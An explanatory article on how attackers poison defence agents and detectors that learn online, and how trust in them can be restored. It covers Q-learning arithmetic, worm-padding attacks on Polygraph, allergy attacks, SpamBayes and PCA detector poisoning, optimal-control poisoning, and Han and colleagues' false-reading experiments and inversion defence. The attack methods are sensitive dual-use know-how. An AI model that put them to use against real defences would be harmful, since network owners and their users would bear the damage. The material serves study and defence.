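# Poisoning of autonomous cyber-defence agents that learn online, and how trust in them can be restored

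## Autonomous cyber-defence agents and how they learn

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that observes a computer network or a single host, chooses a response when something looks wrong, and carries it out itself. It may isolate a machine, reboot it, block an address or plant a decoy. An ordinary intrusion-detection system only raises an alert and leaves the decision to a person. Many designs for defence agents include learning, and in some the agent keeps learning after deployment, from events on the network it protects. An attacker on that network causes some of those events and so influences what the agent learns. Poisoning is the deliberate use of that influence. An organisation that discovers poisoning has to work out what the agent has wrongly learned, undo it, and decide when the agent may act alone again.

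Much of the vocabulary for these agents comes from a NATO research group that began work in 2016 on the defence of military vehicles, vessels and drones. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) sets out a plan for such an agent, covering the parts it would need and how information would pass between them. Kott and colleagues knew of no existing software with the abilities they described. They list five functions: sensing the environment and identifying its state, planning and selecting an action, collaborating with other agents or a control centre, executing the action, and learning.

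### One alert, from sensor to lesson

A small intrusion illustrates the functions. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender on an emulated company network of eight hosts: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three workstations. In the episode they trace, an intruder exploits a WordPress flaw on one of the public servers and gains a shell. The server emits a single alert, which looks like the alerts for every other malformed request that morning.

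The defender first senses the network by polling each host every five seconds. An alert shows up as an increase of one in a counter. Other readings cover whether the host is up, whether a honeypot (a decoy machine or service) is running on it, and whether anyone has touched a trap. No reading shows directly whether an intruder controls the machine. In the AICA design, the agent compares such readings with stored patterns, some of them learned, and starts its planner when they match a troublesome one. The match can easily be wrong. On Du and Kiekintveld's network, for example, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that the defender cannot tell from an intruder's reconnaissance.

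The planner then takes its options from a fixed set of actions. Du and Kiekintveld's defender can isolate a host, reboot it, raise its logging level, deploy a decoy, or do nothing. Isolating the web server at the first alert would have stopped this intrusion but also dropped the sessions of everyone using the site, while doing nothing would have left the intruder a path to the database. The action selector has to weigh the disruption to users against the risk to the database.

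The agent consults others, if it can, before it does anything drastic. Kott and colleagues give a hypothetical timeline in which an agent contacts its command node 0.22 seconds after start-up, turns to neighbouring agents at three seconds, stops waiting at ten, and at twelve diverts the suspected malware into a honeypot on its own authority. To act, the agent sends commands, then checks whether each one worked and whether the situation improved.

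In the last step, the agent learns from what happened. It stores what it did, what it observed afterwards, and a number for how good the resulting state was. In one of Kott and colleagues' examples, the agent checks the file system, finds an unexpected file, deletes it, and later observes traffic to the enemy's control server. This episode gets a value of −0.09. The agent uses such records to update its knowledge, then acts on that knowledge and gathers new records. Kott and colleagues sketch a way to calculate the value, in which experts score each kind of observation for how strongly it indicates hostile activity and the agent adds up the scores, but they admit that this is too simple to work. Any replacement would still have to judge an action by events observed after it.

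Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, gives three reasons for putting an autonomous agent on the protected machine. There are too few human experts to defend all the systems that need it. Sophisticated malware may cut or fake the link to a remote monitoring centre. And an attack on a moving car or an aircraft may require a response within seconds or less, a point he also uses to argue against human intervention in real time. Malware and its methods also change quickly, and an agent with a broken link cannot count on receiving new knowledge from a centre, so Kott and colleagues require it to learn online as well as offline.

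### Reinforcement learning on three machines

Most research on these agents uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, which can be illustrated with a network of three machines: a web server, a database and a workstation.

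The *state* is the condition of the network at one moment, here which of the three machines an intruder holds, so there are eight possible states. The *actions* are to wait or to restore one of the machines to a clean condition. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The *reward* is a number that arrives after each action, and Hicks and colleagues give typical values: −2 when an intruder holds a host, −1 for restoring a host, +0.1 for leaving everything alone. The agent's objective is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

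G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Set γ at 0.9 and suppose that the intruder holds the web server, does not spread, and does not come back once evicted. Waiting for ever brings −1.9 at each step and a return of −19. Restoring the server at once costs 1 and then earns 0.1 per step, for a return of −0.1. On a clean network the order reverses: waiting returns 1, and a needless restoration brings that down to −0.1. The right action therefore depends on a fact that the agent cannot observe, which is why Hicks and colleagues describe the task as a *partially observable* decision process. The agent receives something like one bit per host for a detected compromise, and has to choose on that basis.

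Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to learn a policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions from then on. After each action it receives a reward r, observes the next state s′, and corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The new estimate is the old one plus a fraction α (the learning rate) of the agent's surprise, which is the reward it has just received plus the best return it now expects, minus the return it had expected before.

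Suppose the agent treats "alert on the web server" as a state, with waiting valued at 0.5 and restoring at −0.1. It waits, the intruder turns out to be real, and the reward is −1.9. The best next move, restoring, is worth −0.1, so the experience is worth −1.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −1.99. With α at 0.1, the value of waiting falls from 0.5 to about 0.25. Two more such experiences lower it to about −0.17, below the value of restoring, so the policy changes and the agent now restores the server at every such alert. It also stops collecting evidence about waiting, unless its designers make it try other actions now and then. The formula has no term for who caused the events behind r and s′.

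Real networks are far too large for a table of such values. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, point out that ten computers with ten programs each and ten security settings per program give a thousand possible actions. A neural network usually replaces the table. It takes recent observations as input and outputs either a value for each action or a choice of action. These neural networks can be tiny. CAGE 2, a public competition, used a simulated network of thirteen computers with 158 possible defensive actions. The winning entry considered 36 of those actions, and its largest neural network had 6,372 parameters.

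### Frozen, periodically retrained and continuously updated agents

Whether an attacker in the network can influence the policy depends on when the agent learns. A *frozen* agent learns only before deployment, so nothing that happens in service alters its policy. This is the main argument for the design, but it doesn't protect against training data that was corrupted beforehand. A *periodically retrained* agent runs on a fixed policy while its operators collect records, and they replace the policy at intervals. Records of the attacker's events are stored until the next retraining, so staff have until then to inspect them. In a *continuously updated* agent, each event can change the next decision.

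Kott and colleagues classify agents slightly differently. Their first option is an agent that relies on preloaded databases throughout a mission, and their last is one whose databases, goals and policies all change in real time. Between these is an agent that uses its learning functions only to gather information about the enemy for reporting, without changing its own behaviour. This agent performs the data-collection half of periodic retraining. Their appendix describes the other half, in which agents returning from a contested area upload their records to a central store to benefit other agents.

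Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, built a defender that learns continuously without Q-learning. It keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the network and the attacker. At every time step it observes the intrusion alerts and uses Bayes' rule to reweight each model by how well it predicted them. It then draws a model from the updated distribution, simulates a few steps ahead, and takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest predicted loss. Hammar and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions and if the network stops changing, the distribution settles on the models that best fit the observations.

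They tested it on a virtual copy of a 64-server infrastructure, against Snort, a widely used intrusion-detection and prevention program. Partway through, the mix of alerts shifted. The defender had two candidate models. In the first, ordinary client traffic raises a high-priority alert with probability 0.05, and in the second with probability 0.3. If the defender is sure that no attack is under way, one such alert multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by six. The defender adapted to the shift, and it blocked a larger share of attacks and a smaller share of client traffic than Snort did. The test conditions favoured the defender in two ways. The true model was always one of the two candidates, and the attacker followed a fixed strategy of attacking at every step, without trying to mislead the learning. The method is attractive because it adapts quickly, but this also means that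 a handful of alerts can greatly change the defender's estimate of which model is correct.

### Poisoning, evasion and noise

*Poisoning* means influencing what a system learns by corrupting the data or feedback it learns from. For example, an intruder might stage alarming but harmless events on the web server until the agent learns to restore the server at every alert, which it continues to do after the intruder has left. *Evasion* means fooling the agent without changing its policy, as when an intruder times a theft to coincide with the nightly backup so that the traffic looks routine. However, a continuously updated agent often learns from such episodes, so a successful evasion may become a training example for treating the same traffic as safe.

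Random sensor noise, such as dropped log messages or detector misfires, also corrupts the data the agent learns from. Over many events, these random errors tend to cancel out, or at least to make all the estimates similarly imprecise. A poisoner, however, picks errors that push one estimate in one direction. A method that copes with ten per cent of records being randomly wrong may therefore fail against a much smaller share of wrong records that an attacker has chosen.

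*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley, introduced the field's standard way of classifying these attacks, along three axes.

- *Influence* separates causative attacks, which alter the training process, from exploratory ones, which probe or exploit a system that has already learned. Poisoning is causative and evasion exploratory.
- *Security violation* separates attacks on integrity, in which hostile activity passes as normal, from attacks on availability, in which errors multiply until the system is of no use. A defence agent that has learned to wait while an intruder copies the database has suffered the first; one that keeps isolating healthy machines has suffered the second.
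- *Specificity* runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one machine or one kind of event, to indiscriminate ones that degrade decisions in general.

Barreno and colleagues were considering classifiers such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. Their scheme also applies to agents, but an agent's mistakes directly affect the network. An availability attack on a spam filter loses mail, whereas one on a defence agent can make the agent shut down the network it defends.

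### Deployment in 2026

Lohn and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 23 specialists, and reported in June 2023 that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber-defence system operationally. Research published since then describes better testbeds but does not clearly contradict that finding. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) states that agents trained in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE competitions, are not in operational use. Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 25 experts in November 2025, still describe a simulator as the standard place to train, because an RL agent learns from its mistakes and a working network cannot tolerate many of them.

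Some groups have tested their agents on networks of real hosts. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn in a simulator and then defend real hosts on a cyber range, a closed practice network. An interface translates events into the agent's data model and the agent's choices into commands. The paper notes that most studies built on such simulators never test their agents outside them. Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender for three days directly on an eight-host network, without a separate simulator, and it incurred about half the losses of two standard RL methods. They call this an "operational network", by which they mean real software with emulated users and scripted attackers, not a production network. Their threat model excludes poisoning of the policy, so the result does not show how the defender would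 perform against someone trying to mislead it.

None of these works describes a learning defence agent running on a production network with real users and intruders. Private trials may well exist, since companies and armed forces do not publish everything they run, but the public evidence about poisoning has to come from simulators and testbeds.

Language-model assistants are a separate case, and are already sold for use in security operations centres, where analysts handle an organisation's alerts. Microsoft made its Security Copilot generally available in April 2024 and in March 2025 announced add-on agents for it, including one that sorts phishing reports. Such an assistant typically summarises an incident, drafts a search query or recommends a next step, and an analyst decides what to do. Its use in a centre does not mean that an agent with a self-updating policy controls the network.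 The assistant usually retains information between incidents as stored text, not as values adjusted by reward.

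## How an attacker's events become the agent's training data

A defence agent learns from its observations, its rewards and, in many systems, the labels that analysts or other tools attach to events. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of access an attacker can have to training data. *Write* access, which usually requires a serious breach, lets the attacker alter the data directly. *Append* access only lets the attacker add new data, and can require no more than the ability to send a packet to a monitored machine.

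### Four channels

The first channel is the observed state. The agent observes the network through telemetry, meaning logs, alerts and measurements. An attacker needs control of a sensor, the machine that writes the log, or the link or store between them and the agent to falsify telemetry, but only has to reach something the agent monitors to add to it. For example, anyone on the internet can raise a public web server's alert count by sending it a malformed request, and the new count is accurate because the request did arrive.

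An attacker can easily influence the agent's reward, though changing it directly is harder. A simulator can calculate the reward from the true state because it records which machines the intruder holds. An agent in service has no such record and must estimate the reward from telemetry, as in Kott and colleagues' scheme, which adds up expert scores for signs of hostile activity. Changing the reward directly requires access to the agent's software or to the system that computes the reward. Han and colleagues, whose experiments are described in the next section, assumed this kind of access and flipped the sign of rewards. An attacker who can produce or suppress the scored signs doesn't need that access. For example, if an intruder stops showing signs of activity just after the agent blocks a harmless address, the block gets a good score.

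The detectors that feed an agent often learn from labelled examples. An analyst supplies a label by closing an alert as a false alarm or confirming it as an attack. To forge a label, an attacker needs an analyst's account or write access to the case-management system. Without either, the attacker can still send events that an analyst or an automatic tool will mislabel, or events that get the right label but have misleading contents. Several of the early attacks below used correctly labelled events.

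The last channel is what actually happens on the network after the agent acts. To influence it, an attacker needs a foothold on a machine, a user account, or at least the ability to put load on a service. The agent in the earlier Q-learning example learned to restore the web server at every alert, because it valued restoring at −0.1 and waiting at about −0.17. Suppose the intruder breaks back in immediately after the restoration. The agent receives −1 for restoring and −2 for the compromised host, then sees the same alert, so the experience is worth −3 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −3.09. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of restoring falls to about −0.40 and the agent goes back to waiting. This time the intruder leaves, so the agent receives 0.1 and reaches a clean network, worth 1. This raises the value of waiting to about −0.05, and each repetition raises it further.

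The readings in this example were all accurate. The server was compromised after the restoration and clean after the wait. Waiting is the correct response as long as the intruder keeps up the routine, and it becomes a false lesson only when the intruder stops leaving. Signed logs and tamper-proof sensors would not have helped, because they would have delivered the same misleading events intact. However, the attack is harder than sending packets, because the intruder needs a way into the server that survives restoration.

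### Security tools that learned from their attackers

Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on simpler tools, mostly between 2006 and 2009. These tools filtered traffic or mail and raised alarms, but did not choose among responses as a defence agent does, so the attacks' success rates cannot be used to predict results against a system built in 2026. The attacks are still relevant because most of the attackers needed only append access.

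Several of the tools generated signatures for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. These tools collect suspected worm traffic, extract byte strings that the samples share, and pass them to a filter as a signature. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, attacked one of these tools, Polygraph. In one version of Polygraph, the signature is the set of strings found in every worm sample so far, and the filter blocks only traffic that contains all of them. The attacker pads each copy of the worm with 400 meaningless strings, so the signature comes to include all 400. The attacker then leaves one string out, and the worm passes the filter until Polygraph collects a new sample and deletes that string from the signature. The attacker then leaves out another. The attack works even though every sample Polygraph collects is a real worm with a correct label.

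Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable hosts while Polygraph monitored 1,000 addresses. They assumed that Polygraph would need five samples of an unpadded worm, and in that case it stopped the worm after 4,990 infections, about 0.5 per cent of the hosts. Padding raised the number of infections to 330,000, or 33 per cent, even though the model favoured the defender by assuming that each new signature reached every filter instantly.

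That attacker has to notice when the signature changes. A simpler variant avoids this by giving each copy of the worm each of α padding strings at random, with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ of the strings have by chance appeared in every sample, and these enter the signature. A new copy contains all of them with probability p raised to that number, so the share of copies that the filter misses is

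F = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the filter still misses about 52 per cent of copies after 200 samples. Newsome and colleagues tested the formula on a real exploit for a small web server, replacing its 800 bytes of padding with 400 two-byte strings, and the measured rates matched the formula's. Venkataraman, Blum and Song later proved lower bounds on how long any pattern-extracting learner, not just Polygraph, takes to converge on a correct signature against an adversary (*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, 2008).

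Another version of Polygraph scored each string by how much more common it was in worm traffic than in normal traffic, and multiplied the scores. Padding the worm with meaningless strings fails against this version, so Newsome and colleagues padded it with strings from a genuine but uncommon type of request. Suppose, for illustration, that ten such strings occur together in 5 per cent of normal requests and that each worm copy carries three of them at random. Each string is then six times as common in worms as in normal traffic. A legitimate request with all ten scores 6¹⁰, about 60 million. If the worm's own essential strings occur in one normal request in 10,000, a worm copy scores 6³ × 10,000, about 2.2 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks these legitimate requests, so the operator has to either miss the worm or block them. The attacker can choose which service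 is at risk. The attack is difficult because the attacker has to guess how common the strings are in training traffic that he cannot see.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, describe an attack that makes a filter block legitimate traffic. The attack targets Autograph, which treats a machine as suspicious if it makes many failed connections, and then builds the filter's signatures from whatever that machine sends over its successful ones. The attacker's machines first behave like scanners and then send fragments of an ordinary web page request. Autograph turns these into a signature, and the filter blocks everyone who asks for the page. Autograph keeps a list of strings from normal traffic that it will not use in signatures, but Chung and Mok get around it by cutting the request at random places, which can produce strings that are not on the list.

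Chung and Mok tried this with requests for three university web pages. Two attacking machines picked 30 random fragments per round and sent each one over 50 connections. With fragments of 80 to 160 bytes, one round was very likely to succeed for all reasonable settings of Autograph, and a single resulting signature was enough to make the page unavailable. An obvious remedy is to test each new signature against stored normal traffic before using it, but their follow-up paper described two further attacks that this check cannot stop when the normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

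Spam filters were open to a similar attack through the label channel. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) targeted SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns which words indicate spam. The attacker sent messages filled with dictionary words. The recipient correctly marked these as spam, and the filter learned to treat those words as evidence of spam. With control of only 1 per cent of the training messages, the attacker could make the filter divert so much legitimate mail that it became useless. A narrower attack used words that the attacker expected to find in one particular message, to stop that message from reaching its recipient.

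*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) instead examines poisoning meant to make a detector miss attacks. The detector monitors backbone networks using principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns of variation in data. It learns these patterns from past traffic and raises an alarm when new traffic does not fit them. The attacker adds irregular bursts of junk traffic along one route, so that large swings there become part of the learned pattern and a later flood on that route no longer stands out. Because a sudden large amount of junk could itself raise an alarm, the attacker in the "boiling frog" version starts with a little and adds more at each retraining. The detector accepts each increase because it has already learned from the previous one.

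### A detector that an attacker can drag

A toy detector, purely illustrative, is enough to work out how far a slow attack of this kind can go. The detector keeps a centre c, accepts any point x within distance r of it, and after each accepted point moves the centre slightly towards that point:

c ← c + (x − c)/n

A larger n makes the detector adapt more slowly. All benign points lie at 0, where the centre c also starts. The attacker supplies a share v of the points and wants the detector to accept a point to the right of r. The attacker places each point exactly on the right-hand boundary, at c + r, because the detector would reject a point further out and a closer one would move the centre less.

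An attacker's point moves the centre by r/n to the right, and a benign point moves it by c/n back towards 0. The average movement per point is therefore

[vr − (1 − v)c]/n

This is positive at first and shrinks as c grows. It reaches zero at

c = vr/(1 − v)

For v = 0.2 the expected centre settles at 0.25r. The detector then accepts points out to 1.25r, and an attack that lies further away still raises an alarm, however long the attacker continues. The value of n affects only how quickly the centre approaches this limit. With n = 1,000, the expected centre covers half the distance after about 870 points and nine-tenths of it after about 2,900.

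At v = 0.5 the formula gives c = r. With any larger share, the centre moves past r, and the benign points at 0 are too far away to be accepted, so they no longer pull the centre back. Each further point from the attacker moves it another r/n to the right. The detector then raises false alarms on all benign events and accepts the attacker's. In a single run, chance can also carry the centre past r when the attacker's share is slightly below one half, especially if n is small.

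Kloft and Laskov derived the same limit, v/(1 − v) in units of r, for detectors of this type with any number of dimensions. Their theorem assumes that the detector always accepts benign points, however far the centre has moved. This assumption, which they call artificial, rules out runaway. For v = 0.6 the theorem gives a limit of 1.5r, whereas the toy detector's centre never settles. Real benign traffic is also spread out, not concentrated at one point, so as the centre moves, the detector starts rejecting the benign points on the far side. Each rejection weakens the pull back, so runaway could begin well below v = 0.5.

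They then dropped the assumption and added a safeguard. If the share of benign points that the detector rejects exceeds a limit a, the operator loads a safe earlier state and suspends learning. The expected shift then stays below

[v + a(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − a)]

For v = 0.2 and a = 0.005 this comes to about 0.256, close to the 0.25 of the simpler formula. To rely on the result, the operator needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate, which requires some traffic known to be benign.

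How quickly the detector forgets old data also matters. Kloft and Laskov compared a detector that averages over all past data with one that gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/n, assuming in both cases that the attacker supplies all the new points. The first requires at least n(eᴰ − 1) points for a shift of D radii, because each new point counts for less than the one before, while the second requires only nD. With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 points in the first case and 3,000 in the second. But the first detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the network, and adapting to them is the reason for learning online. Kloft and Laskov also examined a rule under which each new point replaces the stored point most similar to it. In their simulations, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and it grew faster in data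 with more dimensions.

They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and on exploits from 20 classes, generated with the penetration-testing tool Metasploit. The detector represented each request by its three-byte sequences. The exploits lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary. Since a shift of D radii requires a share of at least D/(1 + D), the attacker would need to supply about 5.5 to 15 per cent of the traffic. For one exploit against a Microsoft web server, the formula gave 15.2 per cent; in simulation, the attack failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16.

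These figures suggest that a limit of 0.25r may give little protection, because a real attack may need far less. Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5 per cent of the traffic would be very expensive at a busy public site, which is plausible, but on a quiet internal server 5 per cent may be a handful of requests a day. They also describe how an attacker can deliver the poison in valid requests, by putting it in the body of a request type that does not need one. The web server should ignore this body, but the detector still learns from it. They assume that the attacker always knows the detector's exact state, and justify this by noting that an eavesdropper can train a similar detector on much the same traffic.

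### Poisoning as a control problem

On the toy detector, the attacker's best move is always to push as far as the boundary allows. The choice is harder when larger changes carry a greater penalty, for example because they are easier to notice, and when each change affects what the attacker can achieve later. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats this as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system, in this case the learner, over time with the smallest total penalty.

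At each step t, the environment produces a data point zₜ, the attacker replaces it with aₜ, and the learner updates its model θₜ by a fixed rule f:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

The *state* of the control problem is the pair (θₜ, zₜ), the learner's current model and the data point that is about to reach it. The *control* is the replacement aₜ. The *cost* of a step has two parts:

g = λ × (how far the model is from what the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker changed the point)

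The weight λ is how much the attacker cares about the first part of the cost relative to the second. The attacker wants to minimise the discounted sum of these costs over all future steps. A defence agent solves almost the same kind of problem, but the attacker's environment includes the learner's model.

The attacker in this formulation knows the update rule, the initial model and all the data so far. He doesn't know the future data points or the probability distribution that produces them, so he cannot compute the best plan exactly. Zhang and colleagues proposed two alternatives. In the first, he estimates the distribution from the points he has seen, plans a series of replacements using imagined future data, carries out only the first replacement, and plans again at the next step. In the second, he uses reinforcement learning to train an attack policy in advance on 1,000 earlier data points,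 then applies it without further training. The second method also works when he does not know the update rule.

They proved a limit on what ignorance of the distribution costs him. If his estimate differs from the true distribution by ε (the total of the absolute differences in probability), his discounted cost exceeds the best possible by at most

γCε/(1 − γ)²

where C is the largest possible cost of one step and γ the discount factor. The limit shrinks as he sees more data, but at the γ of 0.99 that they used in their experiments it is very loose. It comes to 9,900Cε, while no strategy at all can cost more than 100C, so the theorem guarantees something only when ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are the better evidence.

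In the simplest one, the data came from two clusters around −1 and +1, and the learner had to find their centres, starting from −2 and +2. The attacker wanted to move its estimates to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 if he did nothing and 3,372 if he minimised the cost of each step separately. Planning ahead reduced it to 1,265, and the trained policy reduced it to 1,267. For an imaginary attacker who knew all the future data, it was 1,256. The successful attackers made large changes early, at a high immediate cost, and then needed only small ones to hold the model in place. This is the reverse of the boiling-frog schedule, because nothing in this formulation rejects a conspicuous point or raises an alarm.

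The pattern was similar on ten real data sets, five with a learner that sorts items into two classes and five with one that finds clusters. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven data sets where Zhang and colleagues let it look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, they limited it to 20 steps to save computing time, and the trained policy did better than the planner. The step-by-step attacker was hardly better than no attack on all ten. An attacker's ignorance of future data therefore gives a learner little protection, at least when those data resemble the past.

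The results are harder to apply to a defence agent. The attacker in these experiments could replace every data point and see the learner's model at every step. An intruder who can only add events to a busy network has much less control, and the cost function has no term for the attacker being caught. The learner's actions also had no effect on the data points, whereas a defence agent can cut off the poisoned data by isolating the intruder's machine, or keep receiving it if it has learned to leave that machine alone.

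## Experiments that poisoned network-defence agents

Much of the evidence about poisoned defence agents comes from a group at the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), Han, Rubinstein and colleagues trained agents to protect one critical server, then repeated the training while an attacker falsified either the agents' rewards or their readings of the network.

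### One server, 32 nodes and two algorithms

Han and colleagues built a software-defined network with 32 nodes and 48 links in an emulator. In such a network, a central program called the controller configures all the switches, so an agent connected to the controller can see and rearrange the whole network. An intruder held three nodes at the start and spread towards the server by a fixed rule, without skipping any node on the way.

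The agent observed 80 bits, one for each node (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). The node bits came from a detector that found 90 per cent of compromises and, before the poisoning, raised no false alarms. At each step the agent had 68 possible actions: isolate and patch any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any of them, move the server to one of three locations, or do nothing. Its reward depended on whether the intruder had taken the server, how many other nodes were compromised, how many could still reach the server, and whether the agent had incurred a penalty for moving it.

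Han and colleagues used two learning algorithms, double deep Q-network (DDQN) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). DDQN is a form of Q-learning that uses two copies of a neural network, one to pick the best next action and the other to estimate its value. This corrects the tendency of simpler versions to overestimate the values of actions. A3C directly learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and also estimates how good each state is. Without poisoning, the DDQN agent learned to isolate four nodes in a particular order, which kept 21 nodes clean and connected to the server. The A3C agent isolated a slightly different set of four nodes and kept 20 clean and connected.

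### False rewards and false readings

In the first attack, the attacker flipped the sign of some rewards. The agent learned from batches of stored experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In each batch, the attacker flipped the one to five rewards whose reversal would most increase the agent's prediction error, up to 5 per cent of all experiences. The attack raised the prediction error and could significantly delay learning, but the agent still learned the best actions.

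The second attack falsified two node readings after every action, without changing the stored rewards. It made one clean node appear compromised (a false positive) and one compromised node appear clean (a false negative). To choose the nodes, the attacker worked out which action the agent would prefer in the true state, tried changing each node's reading in turn, and kept the two changes that made that action look worst. The average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for the DDQN agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C agent.

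Part of the difference comes from the amount of poisoning, since the first attacker corrupted one experience in twenty and the second corrupted all of them. The first attacker also targeted the rewards poorly, flipping those that increased the error most, which did not consistently lower the value of any one action. If an attacker flips 5 per cent of rewards at random, the average reward of every action shrinks by a tenth and the order stays the same. For example, two actions that earned 0.5 and 0.3 would then earn 0.45 and 0.27. To reverse the order, the attacker would have to flip more than 20 per cent of the rewards for the better action and none for the other. That fits within a total of 5 per cent if the agent takes the better action less than a quarter of the time, so a better-targeted attack on rewards might well succeed even though this one failed.

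A false reading also affects learning in more than one way. The agent chooses its next action from the false state, so it often skips the best action and gathers little experience of it. The recorded reward can also change if the system calculates rewards from the same readings. Finally, the value the agent learns for an action depends partly on the state that follows. If the best move in the true next state is worth 1 but the best move in the falsified state seems worth only 0.2, then with a discount factor of 0.9, the update uses a value for the previous action that is 0.72 too low.

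### Attackers with less access

The attacker in these runs could read the agent's model and falsify any node, which few intruders could do. Han and colleagues therefore weakened the attacker in several ways.

They first limited the attack to two false-positive nodes and two false-negative nodes. They chose the nodes that the unrestricted attack used most, but replaced one so that the false positives would not both be right next to the server. The restriction, particularly the limit on false negatives, clearly weakened the attack, but the agents still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without poisoning. For both algorithms, the two false-negative nodes were among the three that the intruder held from the start. This makes the restricted attack more plausible, because an intruder who controls a machine is well placed to silence its sensor.

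In the next experiment, the attacker had no access to the model and instead trained substitute agents, with a different number of layers or with the other algorithm, and chose readings that would mislead them. This worked almost as well as having access, so keeping the model secret gives a defender little protection.

In another variant, the attacker knew which sequence of actions the agent would settle on, and chose readings that made those actions look bad. This did more damage than the general attack, especially to the DDQN agent. Pushing the agent towards a specific wrong action was less effective than driving it away from the right one.

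Finally, the attacker falsified readings only in the first three steps of each training episode. The attack became weaker in every case but still worked. However, those three steps cover most of the decisions that matter, because the unpoisoned agents needed only four isolations to contain the intruder.

Han and colleagues also tried a simple countermeasure. Whenever the agent deliberately chose an action, rather than trying one at random, and received a positive reward, they raised that reward by 5 per cent, up to a maximum of 1. They reasoned that when poisoning begins, the agent's preferred action is probably still the right one, so a small bonus helps to preserve it. The change made the DDQN agent much less vulnerable to the attack restricted to a few nodes. They called the result preliminary and had not tested the method against an attacker who knew about it. The method also depends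 on the agent having learned the right action before the poisoning starts. Once the agent has learned to prefer a wrong action, the same bonus would reinforce it.

### An attacker who sees part of the network

The follow-up, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko et al., 2019), used a larger network of 100 nodes and 172 links. The defender saw the whole network, while the attacker saw either 34 nodes and 46 links or 51 nodes and 80 links, and could spread only along links it knew about. Without poisoning, the best policy preserved 92 nodes when the attacker saw 34 nodes and 82 when it saw 51.

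The attacker trained a substitute DDQN agent on the visible part of the network and used it to choose false readings to feed to the real DDQN and A3C agents. The attacker could use four, six or eight nodes as false positives and two as false negatives, and could add one or two of each per step. In preliminary tests, false readings chosen to discourage the best action did more harm than the alternatives Han and colleagues tried, including random false readings and tampering with 5 per cent of the rewards.

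The attacks worked against both algorithms. They generally did more damage when the attacker saw 51 nodes than when it saw 34, presumably because the larger map produced a substitute closer to the real agent. Adding more nodes to the list of possible false positives also increased the damage.

The number of false readings per step had a less predictable effect. With six possible false-positive nodes, one false positive and one false negative per step did more harm than two of each, for both algorithms and both maps. Han and colleagues explain that an attacker who makes one of each is likely to poison more of the training steps. Making two of each probably uses up the available nodes sooner. With eight nodes available, two of each was the strongest attack in the study, and the defender lost the critical server in almost every run. An operator who looks for poisoning by counting suspicious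 readings at each step could therefore miss the more harmful of two attacks.

### The inversion defence

Nudging the rewards did not work well on the larger network, so Han and colleagues designed a defence that tries to undo the false readings before the agent learns from them. They call it *inversion* because it reverses the attacker's search, looking for changes that make the best action look better instead of worse.

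The procedure starts when the agent receives an experience whose new state may contain false readings.

1. The defender uses the agent's current value estimates to find the action that looks best in the new state as reported.
2. It goes through every node in the network, temporarily reverses that node's reading, and recalculates the value of the action.
3. Among the nodes reported as compromised, it marks those whose reversal raises the value most as suspected false positives. Among the nodes reported as clean, it marks the equivalent ones as suspected false negatives.
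4. It reverses the readings of the marked nodes, up to a fixed number of each kind, and trains the agent on the corrected experience, with or without the original.

The defender does not need to know which nodes the attacker can see or falsify, but must guess how many false readings the attacker adds per step. Han and colleagues tested guesses of one, two and three of each kind against the strongest attack, which added two. The share of runs in which the intruder took the server fell from almost 100 per cent to less than 30 per cent on average. When there is no attack, the defence "corrects" readings that were already right, so they tested that case too. In most of those runs the agent still learned the best policy, and in the DDQN runs where it did not, it preserved one node fewer.

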